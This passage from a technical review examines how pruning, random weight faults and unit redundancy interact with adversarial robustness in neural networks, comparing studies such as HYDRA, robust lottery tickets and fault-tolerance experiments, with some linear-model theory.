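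Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) made the broadest comparison in *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, combining nine pruning methods with three attacks and four architectures. They repeatedly removed half of the remaining weights and retrained. They found "sweet spots", sparsity levels at which a network keeps its robustness or gains a little. With magnitude pruning, a ResNet-18 on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, had sweet spots at 50% and 75% sparsity, but its robustness had fallen steeply by 94%.

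The table shows accuracy under attack (%) in typical results from the four studies.

| Study | Network and data | Removed | Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Fully connected, MNIST | 98.2% of weights | FGSM | 26.6 | 38.2 |
| Guo and colleagues | Convolutional, MNIST | 99.1% of weights | FGSM | 78.9 | 67.9 |
| Wang, Ding and colleagues | Convolutional, MNIST | 98% of weights | FGSM, ε = 0.1 | 70.3 | 47.1 |
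| Jordao and Pedrini | ResNet56, CIFAR-10 | 10% of filters | FGSM, ε = 8/255 | 21.6 | 25.3 |
| Merkle and colleagues | ResNet-18, Imagenette | 50% of weights | PGD, ε = 1/255 | 34.8 | 37.7 |
| Merkle and colleagues | ResNet-18, Imagenette | 94% of weights | PGD, ε = 1/255 | 34.8 | 15.8 |

The positive results all come from weak attacks or small budgets. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Jordao and Pedrini used PGD. Merkle and colleagues did, but with a budget of at most 1/255, an eighth of the usual one for CIFAR-10. They averaged over five training runs but tested each ResNet-18 on only 256 images, so a gain of three points amounts to about eight images. The pruned networks also received more training than the full networks, which may explain some of the small gains, since clean accuracy rose slightly as well.

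Standard networks have almost no accuracy against PGD at the usual budgets, even before pruning. The full MNIST network of Wang, Ding and colleagues had 0.3% accuracy against PGD, and the pruned one had 0.0%. On CIFAR-10, a wide residual network went from 0.5% to 0.0% after pruning. Adversarial training with PGD raised the accuracy of the full networks to 92.5% and 47.1%, respectively. The three or four points that ordinary pruning can add are very small compared with these increases.

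These experiments retrained the surviving weights, so they don't strictly test whether pruning alone can make a standard network robust. Jordao and Pedrini did run an experiment without retraining, in which they removed a single filter at a time. For about 80% of the filters, removal raised FGSM accuracy, even if only slightly, while lowering clean accuracy by no more than one point. This shows that robustness to FGSM is easy to raise slightly, but it is far from showing that deleting filters makes a network robust.

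### Choosing a mask for robustness

Ordinary pruning rules ignore attacks, so a suitable mask may exist even if they fail to find it. Sehwag and colleagues used HYDRA with the worst-case loss to search for one in a standard VGG-16, which had 95.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. Deleting half of the weights and leaving the rest unchanged raised robust accuracy to 43.5%. An adversarially trained VGG-16 with all its weights had 51.9%, so deletion alone achieved 84% of that figure.

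They repeated the search with different starting networks and different goals. One goal was robustness under randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. This makes it possible to prove that no change to the image within a small size limit alters that answer. Each number in the table below is the accuracy (%) of a separate sub-network, chosen for the goal at the top of its column.

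| Training of the full network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under PGD | Proven accuracy with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0 | 43.5 | 53.0 |
| Adversarial | 94.1 | 51.4 | 63.6 |
| For randomized smoothing | 93.7 | 48.8 | 60.7 |

The first column shows that pruning also works in the other direction. The adversarially trained network had 82.7% clean accuracy, but a mask chosen on the clean loss raised this to 94.1%, within a percentage point of the standard network. If finding a robust sub-network showed that a standard network already contained a robust one, this result would also show that an adversarially trained network already contained a standard one.

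The starting weights still matter. Searching for a robust sub-network gave 7.9 points higher robust accuracy in the adversarially trained network than in the standard one. The adversarially trained network was also the best starting point for smoothing, better even than the network trained for smoothing. The table gives only the accuracy that each mask was chosen to maximise, so it doesn't show how much clean accuracy the 43.5% sub-network lost.

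### Robust sub-networks without any trained weights

A standard network may not be necessary. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, ran a similar search in networks with random weights. They gave all the weights in a layer the same size and a random sign, then learned a mask on images altered by seven-step PGD without changing any weights. Because the weights in a layer do not differ in size, magnitude pruning could not rank them, so all the useful information has to come from the search.

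On CIFAR-10, a sub-network with 10% of the weights of a random WideResNet32 had 51.39% robust accuracy under twenty-step PGD at ε = 8/255, compared with 52.27% for the full network after adversarial training. A random ResNet-18 at 80% sparsity came within 2.1 points of its adversarially trained counterpart in robust accuracy and 2.4 points in clean accuracy. The robustness also held under AutoAttack, where a sub-network with 5% of the weights of the random WideResNet32 was 2.5 points more robust than an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with about five times as many parameters.

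The result extends to ImageNet if the random network is large. A sub-network with a quarter of a random ResNet101's weights (10.6 million) had 40.7% robust accuracy at ε = 2/255, compared with 37.1% for an adversarially trained ResNet-18 of about the same size. But a slightly smaller sub-network, with 40% of a random ResNet50's weights, had only 35.2%. This is probably because a larger random network contains more sub-networks to choose from.

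The method works poorly if the mask keeps more than about 60% of the weights, because the sub-network is then too close to the original random network. Fu and colleagues also found no good sub-networks when they had to keep or delete whole channels. The search therefore depends on choosing individual weights, or at least small groups of them.

### Lottery tickets under adversarial training

Another line of research starts from random weights but lets them train after pruning. According to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which Frankle and Carbin proposed for standard training, a large random network contains a small sub-network that can learn the task about as well as the whole. The procedure for finding one is as follows:

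1. Save the network's random initial weights.
2. Train the network and delete its smallest weights.
3. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values.
4. Train the sub-network by itself.

The sub-network is a "winning ticket" if it performs as well as the full network. It should also outperform a network with the same mask but new random weights, since otherwise the initial weights would not matter. If winning tickets existed under standard training but not under adversarial training, that would be a good candidate for a difference in kind.

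Ye and colleagues, whose experiments with small LeNets appear in the previous section, argued that the lottery ticket hypothesis fails under adversarial training. Two later papers give different reasons to reject this conclusion. Li, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Practical Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Adversarial Training*, attribute the failure to the size of the network. They reproduced it with a small LeNet on MNIST at 80% sparsity, where the sub-network gave every image the same label, but the procedure worked with VGG-16 on the same dataset. The failure therefore resembles the one Ye and colleagues saw when they trained small networks from scratch.

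Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, instead blame the way Ye and colleagues divided the deletions between layers. Removing the same share of weights from every layer can leave a small layer with too few, so they ranked all weights together and pruned in several rounds. They did not repeat the LeNet experiment with this change, so their explanation is less well tested. But they cite Cosentino and colleagues, who found robust winning tickets in simple models, which suggests that small size is not the whole explanation either.

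Both papers find winning tickets in larger networks. Li and colleagues deleted 80% of the weights of a WideResNet-34-10 and trained the rest adversarially. Robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was 49.9% to 50.5%, depending on how long the network was trained, compared with 50.1% for the full network. Wang, Liao and colleagues tested a range of sparsities on CIFAR-10, using 100-step PGD. The table shows clean and robust accuracy (%).

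| Weights removed | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 / 49.4 | 78.6 / 44.7 |
| 80% | 81.4 / 48.2 | 79.3 / 45.2 |
| 90% | 70.3 / 47.4 | 78.9 / 45.2 |
| 95% | 70.3 / 39.4 | 68.5 / 40.1 |

Wang, Liao and colleagues conclude that robust tickets exist up to about 80% sparsity. For standard training, they give limits of 88% for ResNet-18 and 92% for VGG-16. The gap looks smaller in their own VGG-16 results, where the robust ticket still matched the full network at 90% sparsity. Winning tickets therefore exist under both standard and adversarial training, though robust ones may need somewhat more weights.

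The network that supplies the mask need not be robust. Li and colleagues trained a VGG-16 on one-step attacks, which left it with 89% accuracy against FGSM but 0.4% against PGD. After PGD training, a ticket with this network's mask did almost as well as one from a PGD-trained network. They also tried a mask from a standard network but don't claim that it worked as well. Wang, Liao and colleagues trained their network for only one pass through the data before each round of pruning. In both cases the ticket learned its robustness mainly during the final adversarial training, so the existence of robust tickets doesn't mean that pruning makes a network robust.

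Fu and colleagues compared their untrained sub-network, which has random weights and reached 51.39% robust accuracy at 90% sparsity, with a trained ticket that reached 50.48% at 80% sparsity. The second figure matches the best result of Li and colleagues. The untrained sub-network scored higher, but so did the full adversarially trained network in the same paper, with 52.27% compared with 50.07% in Li and colleagues' paper. Relative to its own full network, the untrained sub-network lost 0.9 percentage points, while the trained ticket gained 0.4. The comparison shows that an untrained sub-network can be competitive, but not that it is better.

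### Why random networks contain robust sub-networks

In 2020, Malach and colleagues explained why such sub-networks exist by proving that a large enough random network almost certainly contains a sub-network that closely approximates any given target network of limited size. Their proof required the random network to be far wider than the target. Later that year, Pensia and colleagues showed that a random network twice as deep as the target and wider by only a logarithmic factor is enough.

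The second proof approximates each target weight with a sum of random weights. Suppose the target network has a weight of 0.34, and the random network has the values 0.81, −0.62, 0.28, −0.15, 0.47 and −0.33 in its place. Keeping 0.81, −0.15 and −0.33 and deleting the others gives a sum of 0.33, which is within 0.01 of the target. Six values have 64 possible subsets, and each additional value doubles that number, so the required number of random weights grows only with the logarithm of the precision. The random network has to be twice as deep because adding up the values in this way requires an additional layer between each pair of target layers.

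These theorems apply to robustness because the approximation holds for all inputs of limited size, including attacked ones. If the target is an adversarially trained network, a close enough copy will resist nearly the same attacks. A large, untrained random network therefore contains a robust sub-network. It would be no more surprising if a large standard network contained one too, and we could infer little from this about what that network learned from standard training.

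The theorems don't cover a random network of the same size as the target, and they don't guarantee that gradient descent will find the right mask. They also don't apply directly to trained weights, which are not random. Fu and colleagues fill part of this gap by showing experimentally that a practical search works in random networks of ordinary size.

### Choosing a mask as a form of training

Adversarial training adjusts a network's weights. The search for a robust mask solves nearly the same problem by adjusting the scores that determine which weights remain.

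A mask can also store a lot of information. Choosing which half of VGG-16's 15.3 million weights to delete involves about 15.3 million yes-or-no choices, or 15.3 million bits. One label out of ten takes about 3.3 bits, so the labels of all 550,000 images in Sehwag and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 experiments take about 1.8 million bits. The mask could in principle record every label eight times. The search therefore has ample room to learn the task, though this does not mean that it memorises labels.

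The pruning search seems to learn from the images. When Sehwag and colleagues varied the amount of data for pruning a robust network, the search brought little benefit until it had about 5,000 images, and it kept improving with more. Fu and colleagues drew sub-networks of several sparsities from the same random network and found that attacks computed for one often failed against the others. The sub-networks must therefore differ considerably in how they classify attacked images, although they share many of their weights. This makes it seem unlikely that the random network contained one particular robust solution that the search merely uncovered.

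An experiment with a language model shows how much robustness can depend on the mask. In *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets*, Xi, Zheng and colleagues (2022) briefly trained the pre-trained model BERT on adversarially altered word vectors. They used this training to choose the mask, which determines which attention heads and intermediate units to remove. Then they reset the remaining weights to their pre-trained values and fine-tuned them on ordinary text. They tested the pruned model with TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms.

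On IMDB film reviews, this model had 63.8% accuracy under attack. A model of the same size whose mask came from ordinary training had 3.4%, although the two had almost the same clean accuracy. The gap was smaller for short film-review excerpts (28.8% compared with 13.4%) and news (41.0% compared with 32.8%). Both models had ordinary fine-tuning, so the difference must come mainly from the masks.

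This mask is far smaller than the one for VGG-16. BERT has 144 attention heads and 36,864 intermediate units, so the search makes only about 37,000 choices. The pre-trained weights therefore probably contribute more of the robustness than they would if the search could delete them one by one. Still, the mask came from adversarial training, and resistance to synonyms is not the same as resistance to PGD. Xi and colleagues show that a robust structure can survive a return to ordinary training, but they don't show that ordinary training would have produced it.

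### Standard weights compared with random ones

The control for the derivation test is the same search in a random network. We can credit standard training only if the search finds a more robust sub-network in the standard network than in the random one.

Fu and colleagues made this comparison with two architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adversarially trained networks consistently gave the most robust sub-networks, followed by random networks and then standard ones. Standard training had therefore made the weights less suitable for a robust mask than random weights. Sub-networks from standard networks also had lower clean accuracy than those from random ones. The gap between random and standard networks grew at larger perturbation budgets of 12/255 and 16/255.

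Fu and colleagues offer a possible explanation. They added random noise to images and measured how much the output of the last convolutional layer changed. It changed a lot in the standard ResNet-18 and much less in the adversarially trained one. A sub-network of the standard network may inherit some of this sensitivity.

The random control suggests that HYDRA's search reached 43.5% by building a robust classifier despite the standard weights, rather than by uncovering one that standard training had mostly produced. However, Sehwag and colleagues did not include a random network in that experiment, and their search differs in its details from that of Fu and colleagues. Running the same search on a random VGG-16 at 50% sparsity would settle whether this explanation holds for their result.

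The control has a weakness. Fu and colleagues gave the random networks the best of four types of initial weights, in which all weights in a layer have the same size. Trained weights vary in size, which may make them harder to combine regardless of what the network has learned. A better control would shuffle the trained weights within each layer. This would keep their values but destroy their arrangement, so any remaining difference would have to come from what the network learned.

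Trained weights may also be a disadvantage simply because they are specialised for their original task. Fu and colleagues searched for a CIFAR-100 sub-network in a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. At 95% sparsity, this sub-network's robust accuracy was 1.7 points lower than that of one found in a random ResNet-18. Standard networks may rank low partly because of a similar mismatch between their original training and the later search.

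The same search could also help with the discontinuity test if researchers ran it on networks trained with a series of small budgets. If the best sub-network's robustness rose steadily with the budget, starting from the standard network, that would suggest a difference of degree. A sudden rise at some small budget would be much better evidence of a difference in kind than the existence of a robust sub-network.

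## Random deletion of weights and units

Random deletion measures how evenly a network spreads its computation across its weights, whereas pruning selected weights measures how many the network can do without. Suppose a network has 100 weights, of which 90 are zero and 10 carry out all the computation. Magnitude pruning can delete the 90 without changing the network's output. Randomly deleting half of the weights removes about five of the 10 nonzero ones, and the chance of missing all 10 is below one in a thousand. A network can therefore have many dispensable weights and still be fragile under random deletion.

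Most of the evidence on randomly deleting weights comes from hardware engineering. Some chips store each weight in a physical device, and a defect can permanently set that weight to zero. Engineers simulate these "stuck-at-zero" faults by zeroing random weights in a trained network, without retraining it.

### Random faults in a small network

Dangarikar and Merkel ran this test on MNIST digits in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*. Their network has three convolutional layers and one output layer. They trained standard networks for 10 passes through the data. Robust networks received 5 further passes, in which half the loss came from clean images and half from 40-step PGD attacks with ε = 0.3. They then zeroed active weights in steps of 10%, up to 80%. They repeated the experiment five times with different random initial weights.

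The robust networks began to lose clean accuracy at lower fault rates than the standard ones, and the gap became noticeable after about 20% faults. Dangarikar and Merkel also pruned some robust networks by magnitude and retrained them before adding faults. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of the robust networks' accuracy (%) over the five runs.

| Weights pruned first | Clean, no faults | Clean, 40% faults | Under PGD, 40% faults |
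|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.35 ± 0.16 | 70.41 ± 31.10 | 60.47 ± 29.54 |
| 20% | 98.35 ± 0.12 | 80.89 ± 13.83 | 71.07 ± 10.55 |
| 40% | 98.32 ± 0.15 | 93.60 ± 1.36 | 81.07 ± 4.67 |
| 60% | 98.39 ± 0.18 | 89.10 ± 7.02 | 78.95 ± 7.37 |
| 80% | 98.33 ± 0.19 | 72.36 ± 16.96 | 54.82 ± 17.83 |

At 80% faults, clean accuracy was 11% to 13% at every pruning level, which is close to guessing.

Faults affect only the weights that pruning has left active. At 40% faults, the unpruned network still has 60% of its original weights, while the 40%-pruned network has 36%. The pruned network did better by 23 points, but this is weak evidence that pruning and retraining make a robust network more tolerant of faults. The unpruned network's standard deviation of 31.10 over five runs gives its mean a standard error of about 14 points, so the difference is only about 1.7 standard errors.

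The mean may not describe a typical run either. Four runs at 84% and one at 15% would give almost the same mean and standard deviation. In that case, most unpruned robust networks would survive 40% faults fairly well and an occasional one would collapse. Dangarikar and Merkel attribute the variation to the pattern of faults, but the initial weights also changed between runs, so we can't tell from five runs whether a low accuracy comes from an unlucky pattern or a fragile network. Testing many patterns on each trained network would help. Morcos and colleagues did this for units, with ten random deletion orders per network.

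Dangarikar and Merkel suggest that adversarial training pushes the decision boundary away from the training images and that faults push it back. They present this as a hypothesis that fits their results but is not confirmed by them. It could explain why robust accuracy falls, but not why clean accuracy falls early, because a boundary that starts further from the clean images has to move further before it misclassifies them.

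### Extra training and overfitting

The robust networks' five extra training passes are a confound. A fair control would be a standard network given five more passes on clean images. Extra training can reduce tolerance to deletion. When Morcos and colleagues tracked an MNIST network during training, its tolerance to unit deletion began to fall just as the training and test losses diverged, a sign of overfitting. But Dangarikar and Merkel's pruned networks had even more training than the unpruned robust ones and were no more fragile on average, so extra passes alone probably don't explain the result.

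Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, attribute the fragility of robust networks to overfitting. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against consistent predictions for an image and its altered version. As random faults rose from 50% to 90% of the parameters, the robust network's accuracy dropped by 26.93%, compared with 1.14% for a network trained with Tikhonov regularisation, a penalty that discourages overfitting. This comparison does not show how a standard network would have fared, and it exaggerates the robust network's relative fragility if regularisation itself makes networks sturdier.

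For standard networks, Duddu and colleagues report only a proxy for fault tolerance, the gap between training and test accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this gap was 9.26 points for the standard network and 8.19, 10.97 and 17.22 points for robust networks trained at budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. If the proxy is good, fragility increases with the budget, but the network trained at 2/255 is slightly less fragile than the standard one. That would be evidence against a jump in fragility as soon as the budget exceeds zero. The gap was also almost the same for a fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, at 8.60 points after standard training and 8.83 after TRADES.

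### Small errors in every weight

Another way to test sensitivity is to alter every weight slightly instead of deleting some. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021) did this in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, using four-layer fully connected networks trained on MNIST. They used PGD to find a damaging combination of weight changes, each within a fixed limit. The adversarially trained network was less robust to these changes than the standard one. Dangarikar and Merkel cite this result as a precedent, but worst-case changes are a different test from random faults. A network could tolerate nearly all random changes and still be badly damaged by a change in one particular direction.

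Tsai and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the damage. If each weight in the second layer changes by at most ε_w, the lead of class *a* over class *b* can change by at most

$$\varepsilon_w\,\|z^1\|_1\,\|W^3\|_\infty\,\|W^4_a-W^4_b\|_1$$

Here *z*¹ is the output of the first layer, and ‖*W*³‖∞ is the largest sum of absolute weights entering any unit of the third layer. The last factor adds up the differences between the two classes' final weights. So the possible damage grows with the activity before the altered layer and the size of the weights after it. Adversarial training scored about 24% higher on a combined measure of robustness to input and weight changes when it included a penalty based on this kind of bound. Some of the fragility may therefore be an avoidable side effect of ordinary adversarial training.

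A simple model shows how adversarial training can make the loss more sensitive to the weights. Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, studied a linear classifier with weights *w* and labels *y* = ±1. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, its worst-case loss on input *x* is

$$\log\big(1+\exp(-y\,w\cdot x+\varepsilon\|w\|)\big)$$

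The term ε‖*w*‖ adds curvature in directions perpendicular to *w*, so the loss rises faster when the weights move in those directions. The added curvature is proportional to ε/‖*w*‖ and to the probability the model gives to the wrong label. It is zero at ε = 0 and increases continuously from there, which is consistent with a difference in degree rather than in kind.

The paper's theorem has a narrow scope because it assumes that the loss on every training point is at its own minimum, which by Yamada and colleagues' formula requires a perturbation as long as the input itself. Their experiments with ResNet-18 are more relevant, and in them the adversarial loss also became more sharply curved as the training budget grew. But the curvature of the adversarial loss doesn't directly predict how much clean accuracy a network loses when weights are deleted.

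The broadest comparison of accuracy comes from simulated analogue chips, whose electrical imperfections slightly distort the output of every layer. *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars* (Tao, Roy and colleagues, 2021) tested four residual networks, two on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100. Each was trained in the standard way and at four adversarial budgets from 2/255 to 8/255. Robust networks lost more clean accuracy than standard ones in all four architectures. On one simulated chip, the robust networks lost an average of 6.2 points and the standard ones 3.4. On another chip with larger errors, the average losses were 10.3 points for robust networks and 6.4 for standard ones.

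The losses of robust and standard networks still overlap. On the chip with larger errors, one standard network lost 9.83 points. The 16 robust networks lost 10.3 points on average, but one of them lost 20.12, so the other 15 averaged about 9.6 and at least one lost less than that standard network. No single threshold on this measure can therefore separate robust from standard networks across architectures and datasets. The largest loss occurred at a training budget of 4/255 rather than 8/255, so fragility did not rise steadily with the budget.

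*Improving Adversarial Robustness in Weight-quantized Neural Networks* (2020) reports that robust networks are also vulnerable to quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision to save memory. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly consistent across kinds of weight damage, but the evidence on random deletion itself is limited.

### Random subsets of units

The results for units suggest the opposite, although they come from networks that were not robust. In wide networks, many units of the last hidden layer are interchangeable. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes an experiment that kept a random subset of the 512 or 1,024 units in this layer and set the others to zero. For large enough subsets, the test error scaled as the inverse square root of the subset's size. A subset also performed much like a separate network with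 that many units in its last hidden layer.

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, compared ResNet50 networks trained on ImageNet in the standard way with ones trained adversarially, using an ℓ2 budget of 3. They drew random subsets of the 2,048 units in the last hidden layer and trained a new linear classifier on each subset, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. They did this for four other image classification tasks: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, 102 kinds of flowers and 37 breeds of pets.

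Diffused redundancy is the share of a layer's units one can discard at random while keeping a chosen fraction of the full layer's accuracy. If *N* is the number of units and *f* is the size of the smallest random subset that keeps this accuracy on average, redundancy is 1 − *f*/*N*. On CIFAR-10, the standard ResNet50 has a redundancy of 0.90 when the target is 90% of the full accuracy, so about 205 random units are enough.

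The robust ResNet50 had higher redundancy on all four tasks. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this with a second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which does not require a new classifier. CKA calculates how similar the activations of one set of units are for each pair of images, does the same for another set, and scores the agreement from 0 to 1. In the robust network, a random 10% of units had a CKA above 0.9 with the full layer. Two random subsets of 10% had a CKA of about 0.8 with each other, a level that the standard network reached only with subsets of 20%.

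The standard and robust ResNet50s came from different research groups, so their training procedures may have differed in other ways. But the same trend held for WideResNet50-2, where both versions came from the same group. The kind of attack used in training also matters, since a ResNet50 trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 was less redundant than the ℓ2 version.

A single threshold is unlikely to separate the two groups, because standard networks differ so much from one another. The next table shows the percentage of units one can discard from standard networks while keeping 90% of the full layer's accuracy.

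| Standard network | Units in layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 512 | 80 | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 90 | 50 | 20 | 90 |
| WideResNet50-2 | 2,048 | 95 | 80 | 50 | 95 |
| VGG16 | 4,096 | 95 | 80 | 80 | 95 |

On flowers, the range among standard networks alone is 20% to 80%. Redundancy also depends on layer width. When the last hidden layer of a standard ResNet50 had only eight units, the classifier needed around 90% of them. A robust network with a layer that narrow would probably also have little redundancy, so here too a threshold would have to account for size.

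To explain why random subsets of units work so well, Nanda and colleagues compared them with principal components, the directions in which a layer's activity varies most. When *k* was more than about 20% of the layer's units, a classifier trained on *k* random units did about as well as one trained on the top *k* components. This suggests that relatively few directions carry most of the useful information and that many units share them. Training with dropout made almost no difference to redundancy, even at a dropout rate of 0.8, although dropout should encourage a network to copy information across units.

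### How sensitive the output is to each unit

Redundancy concerns groups of units. Suri and Evans (2020), in *One Neuron to Fool Them All*, examined units one at a time. They measured the smallest change in a unit's output that alters the network's classification. For a unit *i* in the last hidden layer, the change needed to make a rival class *r* overtake the predicted class *y* is

$$\Delta_i=\frac{\ell_y-\ell_r}{W_{i,r}-W_{i,y}}$$

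The numerator is the predicted class's lead, and *W* contains the weights from the unit to each class. If the lead is 6 and the unit's weights are 0.5 to the rival and 0.2 to the predicted class, the unit's output has to rise by 20. A low value means the classification is sensitive to that unit.

On CIFAR-10, a standard and a robust VGG-19 had similar distributions of these values, with many sensitive units in both. A third network, trained with a penalty on sensitivity, had a very different distribution, with high values for nearly all units. The measure can therefore detect a difference between networks, but it did not separate the standard network from the robust one. The comparison included only one network of each kind, and Suri and Evans plotted scaled values, so the absolute sensitivities may differ more than the histograms suggest.

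Deleting units also gave similar results for both kinds of network. Removing the most sensitive 20% of units lowered accuracy by 9 points and robustness by 3, but removing nearly half of the units, starting with the least sensitive, made almost no difference.

Suri and Evans also found that adversarial training set more unit activations to zero. Inactive units can be deleted without effect, but they don't explain the redundancy of robust networks, because they make random subsets of a layer less informative. If half of a layer's units never responded, a random 10% of the layer would contain working units equal to only about 5% of it. A robust layer with many inactive units would therefore need even more redundancy among the active ones to produce the results of Nanda and colleagues.

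### Fragile weights and redundant units

A robust network can be both fragile to weight deletion and redundant across units. This is because removing units from the last hidden layer leaves the outputs of the remaining units intact, while deleting weights throughout the network can corrupt the outputs of all units in that layer at once.

Suppose 100 units each compute 5*u* − 5*v*, and the network's answer is the sign of their average. With *u* = 1.0 and *v* = 0.9, each unit outputs 0.5. Any single unit gives the correct answer without the other 99, so the layer is extremely redundant. Now suppose each of the 200 weights is deleted with a probability of 20%. A unit that loses only its second weight outputs 5.0, and one that loses only its first outputs −4.5. The expected average over the 100 units is still 0.4, but its standard deviation is about 0.27, so the sign is wrong in roughly 7% of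 cases. If each unit instead computed 0.5*u*, with a single weight, the expected average would also be 0.4, but the standard deviation would be only 0.02. Both layers contain 100 copies of the answer, but the first is more fragile because each copy depends on two large terms that nearly cancel.

Real robust networks may be fragile for other reasons, and none of these studies measured both redundancy and fragility on the same networks. Nanda and colleagues also trained a new classifier after removing units, which makes a network look more redundant, while the fault experiments left the damaged network as it was. A direct comparison would delete random weights from one copy of each network and random units from another, and report accuracy before and after training a new classifier.

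## Why robustness changes how weights are spread

In most of the experiments so far, robust networks were harder to prune than standard ones and more fragile when weights were removed at random. The simplest theory predicts the opposite, because in a linear model the most common kind of adversarial training gives sparser weights, which should make pruning easier. Deep networks have properties that can reverse this effect, and theorists disagree about how much adversarial training has to change a network.

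### The cost of each weight in a linear model

As the four-weight classifier in the first section showed, an ℓ∞ attack lowers a linear classifier's margin by ε times the ℓ1 norm of its weights *w*. Under an ℓ2 budget, the most harmful change of a given length points directly along *w* or against it, so the cost is ε times the ℓ2 norm. Both are cases of one formula, in which *y* is the correct label (+1 or −1) and δ is the attacker's change to the input *x*:

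$$\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta)=y\,w\cdot x-\varepsilon\|w\|_*$$

Here ‖*w*‖\* is the dual norm, the largest value *w*·*u* can take when *u* has size at most 1 in the attacker's norm.

At ε = 0.1, an ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by 0.1 when *w* = (1, 0, 0, 0) and by 0.2 when *w* = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). An ℓ2 attack lowers it by 0.1 in both cases. If the two vectors fit the data equally well, ℓ∞ training therefore favours the sparse one and ℓ2 training favours neither.

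Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, worked out what this means for a model that predicts a number instead of a class. The adversarial loss becomes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(|y_i-w\cdot x_i|+\varepsilon\|w\|_*\big)^2$$

In linear regression, adversarial training with an ℓ∞ attack closely resembles the lasso, which penalises the ℓ1 norm of the weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. With an ℓ2 attack, it resembles ridge regression, which shrinks weights but rarely to zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, the weights from ℓ∞ training and from the lasso were almost indistinguishable.

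A linear model trained against ℓ∞ attacks should therefore be easier to prune than a standard one. Most of the robust image classifiers in the pruning experiments were also trained against ℓ∞ attacks, yet they were harder to prune, and Ye and colleagues' robust VGG-16 had fewer weights near zero. The linear argument must leave out something important about deep networks.

### A jump at a budget of zero

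The linear model also shows a discontinuity, where a property jumps as soon as the budget exceeds zero. Suppose the only training example is *x* = (2, 1), with a target of 5. Many weight vectors fit it exactly. Standard gradient descent from zero moves only along *x*, so it ends at (2, 1), the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm.

With an ℓ∞ attack, training minimises |5 − 2*w*₁ − *w*₂| + ε(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂|). Raising *w*₁ by 1 reduces the error by 2, while raising *w*₂ by 1 reduces it by only 1, but either change adds ε to the penalty. The best weights (*w*₁, *w*₂) are therefore (2.5, 0) for every budget ε between 0 and 2. Above 2, raising either weight adds more to the penalty than it takes off the error, so the best weights are (0, 0). The number of nonzero weights drops from two to one at the smallest positive budget, then stays at one until the budget reaches 2.

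Ribeiro and colleagues proved a general version for linear models with more weights than training examples. Below a certain threshold, every positive budget gives the same solution, the exact fit with the smallest dual norm. The solution jumps at zero because standard training has many equally good solutions, and even a tiny budget breaks the tie. Yamada and colleagues found that the loss changes continuously with the budget. This is compatible with the jump, because the weights that minimize a continuously changing loss can still change abruptly.

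This jump does not occur under ℓ2 attacks. Standard gradient descent from zero already finds the exact fit with the smallest ℓ2 norm, so for small attack budgets the standard and robust models are identical. Even in the simplest model, then, whether adversarial training produces a different kind of solution can depend on the attacker's norm.

It is unclear whether deep networks behave the same way. At a very small budget, the pull towards the sparse solution is weak, so training of ordinary length might not reach it. An experiment could then show a gradual change even if the ideal solution changes abruptly.

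### Rows and directions in a deep network

A linear classifier has a single row of weights, but a layer of a deep network has one row for each unit. An attacker can exploit whichever rows or directions respond most strongly, so how the weights are arranged matters as well as how many there are.

The norm ‖*W*‖∞ measures a layer's sensitivity as the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. It is the most that any unit's input can change when every value entering the layer changes by at most 1. For ℓ2 changes, the corresponding measure is the spectral norm ‖*W*‖₂, the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a change in its input. This factor is the layer's largest singular value. The table compares three 4 × 4 layers with the same Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared weights.

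| Layer | Nonzero weights | Frobenius norm | Largest row sum | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights 0.25 | 16 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 on the diagonal, otherwise 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One row of 0.5s, otherwise 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The two sparse layers have the same number of nonzero weights, but the layer with a single active row is four times as sensitive to ℓ∞ changes as the diagonal layer. It has one singular value of 1 and three of 0, while the diagonal layer has four singular values of 0.5.

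In *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, Barsbey and colleagues prove a general inequality for such layers:

$$\|W\|_\infty\le\frac{1-q_\nu}{1-\beta_\nu}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{h\,k_r}+h\,q_r}{k_\nu}\,\|W\|_F$$

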